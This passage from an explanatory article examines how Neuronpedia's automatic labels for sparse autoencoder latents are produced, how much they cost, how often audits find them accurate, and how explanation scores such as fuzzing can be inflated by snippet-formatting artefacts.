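The second case is latent 14110 at layer 20. Under the old method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "bracketed citation numbers within texts", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a similar answer. Lin reported that the token after every peak was "8", and that the new prompt produced "say 8". (The latent's page on Neuronpedia has "say number 8".)

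The evidence for this label is weaker than for "cities". The top logits are code fragments and words in old spellings, such as "itſelf", which are unrelated to 8. The latent is active on 4.6% of the tokens in its corpus, about 145,000, and "8" is very unlikely to follow most of them. An 8 did come next in the strongest examples, but that doesn't show that the latent made the model predict it. To test this, a researcher could switch the latent off in such passages and measure whether the probability of "8" falls.

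For latent 11060 at layer 21, the old 23-word label described sound effects from two 1970s television series about bionic heroes. The new label is "sounds", which fits the top logits on Neuronpedia, including "sounds", "noises" and "loud". But when a user reran the old method with GPT-4o mini, it produced "references to sound or auditory experiences associated with specific events or scenarios", which is wordy but has the same general meaning as the new label. The original mistake may therefore have been due as much to the explainer as to the prompt.

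Lin chose these cases to show the method's advantages, and all three come from late layers, where the top logits tend to be more informative. He ran the method on layers 16 to 25 of these transcoders and made its labels the default in attribution graphs, where long labels take up too much space.

He also conceded that the method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it encourages short answers and often relies on lists of single tokens. He had not yet found a clear example of this.

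*Not all features are created equal* describes two failures of this kind in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. One latent is active on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on slashes in general. Every peak activation was on a slash, so the explainer followed the first instruction and produced the label "or". Another latent, labelled "O", is active in discussions of big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. In both cases the explainer based the label on a shared token without going on to use the context.

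The article's alternative, AIR, makes this decision instead of the explainer. It uses a sentence embedder, a small model that turns text into vectors, to compare the latent's examples at several lengths, from the peak alone to longer passages. The aim is to find the length at which the examples are similar to one another but different from other latents' examples. The explainer then receives the examples only at that length. For the slash latent, AIR selected a short passage around the peak, and the label became "coffee or tea, case insensitive". But AIR also failed on big O notation, where it selected the single token "O" and the explainer labelled the latent "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty".

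### Simpler prompts for stronger explainers

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* leaves out the logits and shows the explainer model only the peaks and about 24 tokens around each. Its explainers have included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Without the logits, its labels usually describe what activates a latent. For example, Neuronpedia labels one latent at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B "explains". That latent lowers the logit of "explains" more than that of any other token, and raises the logits of "what", "how" and "that", which often follow "explains". A one-word label can therefore refer to the latent's input, as here, or to its output, as in "cities", and the only clue to which is the method's name under the label.

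Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* includes the logits again but drops most of the instructions and examples, relying instead on the explainer's judgement. It is intended for Gemini 2.0 Flash or better. The explainer's instructions are to write 3 to 20 words, never use phrases such as "words related to", and find a pattern instead of listing tokens. These rules are known partly because an explainer repeated them in its answer, which Neuronpedia stored as the label.

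In that case Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote a long analysis of the evidence, listed several possible patterns and ran out of space before settling on one. The same happened with another latent, whose label on Neuronpedia breaks off mid-sentence. Other labels contain both the reasoning and an answer, such as the one about famous titles and another on Neuronpedia that ends with "model name tokenizer loading". A person can easily spot these labels, but a program that downloads thousands of labels may not, so any label from this method that is much longer than 20 words is worth checking. Labels that break the other rules are harder to detect automatically. For example, "Mistborn, Stature, blowers" lists tokens instead of describing a pattern.

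### Why labels on one site differ

Neuronpedia does not replace all its labels when it introduces a new method, so labels from different methods exist side by side:

| Method | Evidence | How it keeps labels short |
|---|---|---|
| `oai_token-act-pair` | Every token with its activation | Asks for a short explanation |
| `np_token-act-pair-logits` | The same, plus top logits | Asks for conciseness and no padding |
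| `np_max-act-logits` | Peaks, next tokens, nearby text, top 10 logits | Gives examples and tidies the answer |
| `np_max-act` | Peaks and nearby text | Forces concise answers |
| `np_acts-logits-general` | Peaks, next tokens, nearby text, top 10 logits | Asks for 3 to 20 words |

In late 2025, Neuronpedia announced in its *Fall Update* new labels for many Gemma Scope dictionaries, written with a "General Explainer" designed for models that reason before answering. For Gemma 2 2B, the update covered only layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24, at widths of 16k and 65k, and so left out layer 12, which many researchers have studied. Differences between the labels for layers 12 and 16 may therefore be partly due to the labelling method.

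The label can also change with the explainer, even when the method stays the same. Neuronpedia has three `oai_token-act-pair` labels for latent 3553 in layer 6 of Gemma 2B. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both described place names, while GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations". Neuronpedia also shows that, with `np_max-act-logits`, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled one latent at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B "con", while GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech". The example text is about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have described a piece of a word and GPT-4.1 nano the subject of the text.

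Sometimes the labels mostly agree. For one latent at layer 21, the Neuronpedia labels from three methods all mention places or proper nouns. For another, at layer 20, two labels refer broadly to cities or locations, but the third, "Location followed by a dash", is more specific. A reader can test it by entering a city's name with and without a dash.

Neuronpedia users can write labels themselves or request a new automatic one with a method and explainer of their choice. An account name next to a label shows who requested it. For example, the first neuron of GPT-2 small has an old GPT-4 Turbo label about names and locations, and a label that a user requested from GPT-5 about an NBA player and repeated numerals. A vote may show which label readers prefer, but a test is still needed to check whether the label is accurate.

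Other latents have no label. Neuronpedia provides automatic labels for "many" latents, according to its documentation. The data that Lin released in March 2025 had fewer explanations than latents, and some latents had several, so many probably had none. Some latents never activate on the corpus, so the explainer has no examples to work from. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that such latents made up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 dictionaries.

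A label may also be missing because it hasn't been generated yet. Google released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025 with the files ready to use, but according to a notice on Google's demo page, Neuronpedia was still generating labels and expected to finish by 26 January 2026.

Researchers who quote a label should record the latent's number, the method and explainer that produced the label, and the date they read it, because the page may later have a different label.

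### What a label costs

Price helps explain why so many labels come from small, cheap models. On 30 July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about 0.09 or 0.6 cents per latent. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per latent. EleutherAI also estimated the cost of each step per million latents:

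| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | $160 | $3,400 |
| EleutherAI's scoring tests | $125 | $2,540 |
| OpenAI's original scoring test | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Writing a label was cheap even in 2024. Most of the cost of the older approach came from scoring, which may be one reason many labels have no score. At these prices, writing labels for the 64 million latents of Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $10,000 with GPT-4o mini and $218,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not including the cost of collecting the activations.

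These prices are out of date, but the cost still depends on how much text an explainer processes. *Not all features are created equal* used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label 500 latents with several methods. AIR needed a ninth as many tokens as `np_max-act-logits` and a sixtieth as many as `oai_token-act-pair`. By this measure, Neuronpedia's switch to `np_max-act-logits` cut token use by a factor of six to seven.

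Cheap labelling also makes it practical to show the explainer a better selection of examples. EleutherAI found that labels based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, while labels based on examples from the whole range of activations also covered weaker ones. Neuronpedia's `np_` methods concentrate on the strongest examples. However, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of Neuronpedia's README, the site's labelling server uses EleutherAI's software, which the README also recommends for labelling in bulk.

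### Describing what a latent does to the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues went further than adding logits to a prompt. They tested descriptions based only on a latent's effect, using two methods. VocabProj resembles the calculation behind Neuronpedia's logits panel:

`w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)`

Here d is the latent's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and W_U is its output matrix. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what they have in common. This method needs only one matrix multiplication and no corpus, but it leaves out the layers between the latent and the output.

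TokenChange includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then repeats the run with the latent held at a high value. For each token in the vocabulary, it averages the change in the token's logit over all positions. The explainer receives the 20 tokens with the highest averages and the 20 with the lowest. Because the method intervenes in the model, it measures an actual effect, but an artificially strong activation may not have the same effect as a normal one.

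A latent's description can cover both the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main example, a latent is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it makes words about war more likely. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. The researchers combined the two kinds of evidence by giving all of it to one explainer or by joining separately written descriptions. Both approaches generally did better than any single method in their tests.

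Output-based descriptions can also cover latents that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that seemed dead on Neuronpedia and wrote prompts based on their output tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token. The latents that activated were therefore not dead, but their response to such unusual prompts is weak evidence of what they do in ordinary text.

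Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they work poorly for latents that no set of words can express, for example one that tracks a token's position in a passage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish the concepts a latent promotes from those it suppresses.

### Reading the direction itself

A more recent approach trains a language model to turn a latent's direction into a label without looking at examples or top logits. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert the direction d into the model's own activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

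`h' = h + α · n · d / ‖d‖`

Here h is the activation at one token, n is the average length of the activations where the direction is added, and α sets the strength. Suppose there is only one token and its h is (3, 4), so n is 5. With α = 1, adding the French direction (0, 1) from the toy dictionary gives (3, 9). The later layers process this altered activation, and the model writes a label.

An untrained model does this unreliably, so Meng and colleagues trained the layers after the insertion point on pairs of directions and Neuronpedia labels. Another language model first removed pairs whose examples had no coherent pattern, or whose label was vague or poorly supported. Training used 12,000 to 48,000 pairs per dictionary. The trained model can then label new latents without running a corpus through the model. To label a dictionary from another model, it needs a matrix that translates directions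 from that model's activations into its own.

The default version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for about half of the unseen latents in two large test sets. Meng and colleagues note that matching labels may still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are inferred from examples. If those labels share a systematic error, a model trained on them may learn the error and still score well.

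*SAEExplainer* also inserts the direction and starts from Neuronpedia's labels, but then uses the latent's real activations to improve on them:

1. The explainer writes several candidate labels for a latent.
2. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate.
3. The target model and its SAE process the texts. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
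4. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write one that scored clearly lower.

If three candidates scored 40, 28 and 0, and the required gap was 20%, the training would contrast the first with the second. The second scored 30% below the first, which is a large enough gap, and the explainer learns a finer distinction from a near miss than from an obvious failure. The process then repeats with the improved explainer.

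Neuronpedia's label for one latent in Gemma 2 9B is about web development and programming instructions in general. A text about HTML based on this label did not activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* produced a label about the programming language Dart, and a text based on that label activated the latent at 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6.

Because this reward counts only the strongest activation, a candidate label can score highest even if only one of its texts activates the latent strongly. The training may therefore favour labels that name many specific triggers over labels that describe the latent's whole range. The Dart label names the language, a library, a file, a class and two programming terms, and the high activation doesn't show which of them the latent responds to.

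## How often the labels are right

The web-development label for a latent about Dart code is one of many that failed. Between January 2025 and August 2026, several groups tested samples of Neuronpedia's labels, and the share that passed ranged from about 12% to 70%. Much of that range is because the groups studied different dictionaries and had different standards for a correct label. Stronger explainers usually produced better labels for the same latents.

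### Three ways for a label to be wrong

A label can be too narrow and miss some of the texts that activate the latent, or too broad and cover texts that don't. It can also describe the activating texts correctly without describing the latent's effect on the model's output.

A label may pass a test for one of these faults and fail a test for another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for the expression "under someone's belt" that is labelled "belt". Suppose a corpus has 400 passages that mention belts, and the latent is active only on the 100 that contain the idiom. The label fits all 100, so a reader who compares it with the examples on a feature page will find nothing wrong. But the other 300 passages also mention belts and do not activate the latent. A language model asked to write sentences about belts would probably write about clothing, and most of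 its sentences would not activate the latent either.

The effect on the output is a separate matter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined a latent at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B with the label "References to political events and milestones". The tokens it promotes are about days, weeks and months. They compared input-based and output-based descriptions for 100 Gemma Scope latents, using only descriptions that had passed their tests:

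| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output description more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A label that is right about the input may therefore still be a poor guide to what happens when someone steers with the latent.

### Testing labels with new sentences

In January 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues published a test of whether labels predict what activates a latent. For each label, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The researchers recorded the latent's highest activation in each sentence. A label passed if the average was higher for the matching sentences than for the unrelated ones.

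They took 360 latents per model, from the residual stream and the MLP, and also had GPT-4o mini write new labels from Neuronpedia's activation data:

| Model | Dictionaries | Neuronpedia's labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, 16k and 65k | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope, 32k | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI's, 32k and 128k | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the differences between old and new labels could be due to chance. The low scores therefore seem to come from the labelling method, not from a particularly bad batch of labels on Neuronpedia.

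A score near 0.5 may look like coin-flipping, but a random label would do much worse. Most latents are inactive on most text, so with a random label both averages would usually be zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Latent 7488, for example, is active on 0.077% of tokens. If five unrelated sentences have 100 tokens in total, the chance that any of them activates it is about 7%:

`1 − (1 − 0.00077)^100 ≈ 0.07`

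The results support this. The weakest descriptions in the study, based only on output tokens, passed 6% of the time for GPT-2's MLP latents. About half of Neuronpedia's labels therefore contained real information about the input, but they were not necessarily good descriptions, because a single weak activation in one of the five matching sentences can be enough to pass.

A second test measured whether the labels described the latents' effects. The researchers held a latent at a high value while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random latents. GPT-4o mini chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would score 33%. Neuronpedia's labels scored 49.6% for Llama's MLP latents, 44.1% for GPT-2's residual-stream latents and 34.0% for GPT-2's MLP latents.

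If the judge recognised the right texts for a share k of the labels and guessed for the rest, then

`score = k + (1 − k)/3`

This gives k = 24%, 16% and 1%, so the labels for GPT-2's MLP latents were almost useless for predicting the effect of steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this test fairly noisy, and MLP latents may be harder to steer with. The judge is less likely to be the problem, because it did better than human annotators on a sample of 100 latents.

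### Four measures instead of one

Puri and colleagues used four measures to find out why a label fails. They tested about 1,000 random latents from each of two Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Measure | Procedure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The judge writes texts that fit the label, for comparison with ordinary texts | `abs(2P − 1)` |
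| Responsiveness | The judge sorts existing texts into those that clearly fit the label and those that don't | `abs(2P − 1)` |
| Purity | The same sorted texts, ranked by activation | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | The model continues texts while the latent is stronger, weaker or reversed | `(R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0)` |

P is the share of pairs in which the text that fits the label activates the latent more strongly than the other text. If the label makes no difference, P is 0.5 and the score is 0. R is the share of continuations that fit the label. R_0 is R with the latent switched off, and R_max is the highest R at any other setting. If R_max is no higher than R_0, faithfulness is 0.

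A label's average precision is lower when unrelated texts rank near the top. Suppose the four most activating texts are, in order, a match, a non-match, a match and a non-match, and no other texts match. Precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, where two of the three texts so far fit the label. The average of these two values gives a purity of 0.83.

Puri and colleagues also wrote their own labels, with a different prompt and more examples:

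| Width and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16k, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65k, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65k, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Clarity was the lowest of the three input measures in every row. Many labels were close to the right subject but too imprecise for a language model to write texts that activated the latent. Responsiveness is less sensitive to this fault, probably because the researchers took 50 of each 500 existing texts from the latent's strongest activations. In such a sample, most texts that mention a belt might well contain the idiom, so the label "belt" would seem accurate.

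The new labels had an advantage because the researchers had used these measures on this layer to improve their prompt. More worryingly, a much simpler method scored about the same as or better than Neuronpedia's labels for the 16k dictionary on clarity (0.42) and responsiveness (0.72). This method lists words that are unusually common in a latent's examples. It was clearly worse only on purity, at 0.53.

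Latent 1139 shows that labels can fail in different ways. Neuronpedia labelled it "references to problematic situations or conflicts that cause trouble". A description that mentioned the words "into" and "trouble" had higher clarity, but the single word "trouble" had higher faithfulness than either. The best description depends on whether the reader wants to know when the latent is active or what it makes the model write.

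The label for latent 9295 is more clearly wrong. It mentions JavaScript code, but the latent responds to random strings of letters, such as "eklovlfjkeos" at the start of a comment about Facebook. Both labels for latent 3286 in the 65k dictionary were wrong. Neuronpedia's was about function definitions, and the researchers' was about mathematical expressions. The researchers had removed line breaks and similar formatting from their texts, so their explainer lacked the examples it needed.

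### The same latents with stronger explainers

*SAEExplainer* compares Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with the site's labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with labels from its own trained explainer. For each of 300 latents per layer, a language model wrote ten sentences based on the label. Generative accuracy is the share of these sentences that activated the latent to at least about half of the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia, a much stricter standard than any activation at all.

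| Model and layer | Width | Default | GPT-5 | Claude | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16k | 21% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 16k | 28% | 49% | 49% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 32k | 34% | 54% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 32k | 28% | 47% | 50% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 131k | 38% | 35% | 44% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 131k | 16% | 19% | 19% | 27% |

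In the two smaller models, labels from GPT-5 and Claude did roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as the default ones, so many of the default labels could have been better. The trained explainer did best in every row, but its training rewarded labels that led to strongly activating texts, which is close to what this test measures.

A test with people avoids some of this circularity. Three annotators each judged 50 latents. They read a label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the latent, and chose the one they thought did. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average:

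| Labels | Average correct out of 50 | Share recognised, after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 31.00 | 24% |
| GPT | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude | 40.67 | 63% |
| Trained explainer | 43.67 | 75% |

The sample is small, but the order is the same as in most rows of the larger test. The sample also suggests that the default labels help readers little with the hardest task, telling an activating text from a similar one that leaves the latent inactive.

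A stronger explainer can still give a wrong label. GPT-5 labelled latent 31936 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" A sentence with several such verbs did not activate the latent. The latent seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles, which GPT-5 overgeneralized to a grammatical category.

Neuronpedia's labels are also used to train other explainers, which gives another way to test them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce the labels of Llama Scope latents from the latents' directions. For 1,550 latents left out of the training, they measured how well another language model could predict a latent's activations from its label. The average correlation with the true activations was 0.433 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.456 for those of the best trained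 model. The trained model's labels were slightly better, perhaps because errors in individual Neuronpedia labels partly cancelled out during training. When a new method disagrees with a Neuronpedia label, the label may well be wrong.

### Bad labels and latents without a clear pattern

In all these tests, a label can fail because the explainer missed a pattern or because there was no pattern to find. Meng and colleagues separated the two by reading the examples themselves. In work published in August 2026, they took 200 random latents from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of width 262k, for layer 31 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model:

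| Judgement | Latents | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the top examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11.0% |

About half of the labels were right for the 45 latents that had a pattern to describe, though with so few latents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 65%. For the other 155, no short label could have been right, except perhaps "no clear pattern", so it would be misleading to conclude that 88.5% of the labels were bad. Puri and colleagues used a prompt that instructs the explainer to answer "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the examples have no common theme.

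A better explainer or better evidence can correct a bad label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the share of labels that passed their input test from 44% to 60% for GPT-2's residual-stream latents by adding output tokens to the examples they gave the same explainer. Some of the gain may have come from longer descriptions, which have more chances to include an activating word. But at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, even the best labels in *SAEExplainer* had a generative accuracy of only 27%. Many latents at that layer may have no description that would do much better, though a better explainer might find one.

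Some of the 155 latents might still make sense with longer passages, a different corpus or evidence about their effect on the output.

The choice of layer probably made the result worse too. After their manual check, Meng and colleagues used a language model to filter the labels of whole dictionaries. The model kept a label only if the examples were consistent, the label was specific and at least seven of eight examples matched it. The sizes of their training and test sets imply that between 5% and 10% of the latents at layer 31 had labels that passed, compared with at least 19% at layer 16. The layer 31 range is consistent with the 11.5% from the manual check. Layer 31 is in the middle of the model, and *SAEExplainer* also found that label quality dropped at the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and 27B.

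### Accurate labels that fit many latents

A label can pass every test described so far and still not distinguish its latent from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and the very small Pythia-70M. The labels came from human experts in an earlier project, not from Neuronpedia. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents.

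McCann measured how much a label narrows down the choice of latent. Picking one of 722 latents takes log2(722) = 9.5 bits of information, and the labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. That leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven latents (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The most common labels are nearly all about singular and plural words, and many of the Gemma latents came from the same area of meaning. The 101 "plural nouns" latents also came from 18 layers across two models. A model may well represent plural nouns in several layers, so the same label could be correct for each. But the labels did lose some differences, since the experts described some of these latents as active mainly in algebra or scientific writing.

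*SAEExplainer* runs a similar test on Neuronpedia's own labels, using 2,000 latents from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the 10% of pairs whose directions are least similar and measures what share of them are also among the 10% of pairs with the most similar labels. If directions and labels were unrelated, that share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for the trained explainer's. Latents that pointed in very different directions were therefore more likely than chance to have very similar default labels.

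For example, one such pair had the default labels "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer described one latent as styling elements in HTML and CSS, and the other as code for filling and updating databases.

### Why there is no single error rate

The main results for Neuronpedia's labels are hard to combine:

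| Source | Latents | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 360 in each of three models | Matching sentences activate the latent more than unrelated ones | 41–49% of labels |
| Puri and colleagues | About 1,000 in each of two dictionaries | Clarity, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.43 and 0.29 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 300 in each of six layers | Same as Gur-Arieh and colleagues | 38–70% of labels |
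| *SAEExplainer* | The same latents | New sentences reach about half the maximum activation | 16–38% of sentences |
| Meng and colleagues | 200 in one layer | People find a coherent pattern and an accurate label | 11.5% of latents |

The choice of test standard alone can change the result by a factor of three. For the same latents and labels at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, 63% of the default labels passed the lenient sentence test, but only 21% of new sentences met the stricter threshold. If only one in five sentences produced from a label activates the latent, and only weakly, the label can pass the lenient test and score zero on the strict one.

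The dictionaries also differ. Puri and colleagues found lower scores at a width of 65k than at 16k, possibly because wider dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label is more likely to miss. The manual check used a chat model's dictionary four times as wide as the 65k one, so its result can't be applied to the popular 16k dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

Labelling methods change, and most of the labels in these audits came from GPT-4o mini, so the results don't show how accurate Neuronpedia's newer labels are. The scores on the site don't show this either, because they come from a different test, called fuzzing, which has its own problems. Those scores averaged 0.845 in the 1,001 scoring runs examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026).

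The audits all found that the default label for a randomly chosen latent is often wrong or too vague to predict new activations. For the dictionaries they covered, an untested label is best treated as a guess that may well fail.

### Why browsing gives a better impression

A visitor to Neuronpedia may find the labels more convincing than these results suggest. Meng and colleagues noticed that low-numbered latents were more likely to have good labels. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first latents form the small inner dictionary. These latents represent more general concepts, which are probably easier to describe.

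The trained model also did better on low-numbered latents in one dictionary, but not in another. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, it agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 80.5% of well-labelled latents with low numbers and 56.1% of those from the whole dictionary. For a 65k dictionary at the same layer, the figures were 56.5% and 65.9%. The advantage of low numbers may therefore not apply to every dictionary or every measure.

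Someone who opens the latents in order from 0 is still likely to overrate a wide Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. The first 1,000 latents make up only 0.4% of a dictionary of width 262k. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries are not Matryoshka SAEs, so there is no similar reason to expect their first latents to be better.

Searching by label can have a similar effect in any dictionary. A search for "dogs" finds latents whose labels mention dogs, but ordinary searches are less likely to find latents without a describable pattern. A visitor can get a fairer impression by generating random numbers and opening the latents with those numbers. In a random sample of 50, the share that seem well labelled will usually be within 14 percentage points of the share in the whole dictionary, judged by the same standard.

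## What an explanation score measures

Some labels on Neuronpedia have a score, which measures how well a language model can use the label to predict where the latent is active. A high score doesn't settle whether the label is right, because scores also depend on how a program chose and prepared the test snippets. In the site's stored tests, simple rules that ignore the label did better on average than the language models.

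Few labels have a score. In 2026, Xupeng Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found large numbers of stored scores for only one dictionary, Bloom's for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the first 1,200 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 12 had a score. Chen also searched 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma Scope latents, and found only one additional run. Most of the evidence about Neuronpedia's scores therefore comes from one layer of a small, old model.

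### Three ways to score a label

Simulation is OpenAI's original method. The scorer reads the label and predicts the latent's activation on every token of some test passages, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a, pooled over all tokens in all passages:

`r = Σ(a − a_mean)(p − p_mean) / √(Σ(a − a_mean)² × Σ(p − p_mean)²)`

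A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the invented date latent from earlier, two labels might lead to these predictions:

| | The | lease | ends | on | 4 | May | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | |
| Prediction from "dates" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.99 |
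| Prediction from "numbers" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 |

Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because only the pattern matters.

The test passages usually combine the latent's strongest examples with random text. This gives steadier scores from a small number of passages, but *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains that it also introduces a bias, because labels that fit only the strongest examples can score well.

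Simulation can also give high scores to labels that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the label "stop", a scorer would predict activity on every "stop" and could still get a high correlation.

Detection and fuzzing ask only yes-or-no questions, so they cost much less. Paulo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a latent is inactive on most text, so most of the variation in its activity is between "on" and "off". Their example is a label about positions in American football, specifically the tight end:

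- In detection, the scorer reads the label and several unmarked snippets, and decides which ones activate the latent. It should accept "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject a snippet about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
- In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each snippet, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. It should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about" in a sentence about coaches.

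A vague label such as "American football" might score well in detection, but it wouldn't help the scorer tell a correct mark on "tight end" from a wrong one on "coaches". Using both tests can therefore show whether a scorer that picks the right texts can also identify the words that activate the feature.

EleutherAI found that the average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores. When its researchers inspected individual latents, however, they found that the scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked tokens, even though the program had chosen these at random. They suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer.

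### Why accuracy needs balancing

A typical stored run on Neuronpedia contains one scorer's answers for 25 snippets, of which 20 activate the latent and 5 do not. A scorer that always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight:

`balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active snippets accepted + share of inactive snippets rejected)`

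| Scorer | Active snippets right | Inactive snippets right | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the label, with some mistakes | 18 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Always answers "yes" | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The two scorers differ by 0.04 in plain accuracy but by 0.25 in balanced accuracy. A single run is also imprecise because there are few inactive snippets. Each mistake on an inactive snippet lowers balanced accuracy by 0.10, four times as much as a mistake on an active one.

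### How the snippets give away the answer

Chen tested whether a rule could get a high score without using the label or the words of a snippet. The main sample was 500 random latents from the GPT-2 dictionary, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The scorers' average balanced accuracy was 0.838. (Neuronpedia displays a different score for 112 of the runs, which is why the average of the displayed scores is 0.845.)

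The number of marked tokens is one clue to whether a snippet is active. In an active snippet, Neuronpedia's program marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest. An inactive snippet has no activations, so the program marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the active snippets, including weakly active ones, rounded up.

In "The lease ends on 4 May", three tokens are active, but only "4" and "May" reach 30% of the maximum. If every active snippet were like this one, active snippets would have two marks and inactive ones three, so a rule that answered "no" to every snippet with three marks would always be right. In the real runs, active snippets had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones 3.6. The count rule, which answers "yes" unless a snippet has exactly n marks, reached 0.969.

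Cropping gives another clue to which snippets are active. The GPT-2 snippets are 17 tokens long, and the program centres active ones on the latent's strongest activation. As a result, the ninth token was the most active in 91.3% of active snippets, so the program marked it. The program also resets its random number generator to the same starting value before marking each inactive snippet, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token had a mark gave a score of 0.979. This rule would still have scored 0.880 with freshly drawn random positions.

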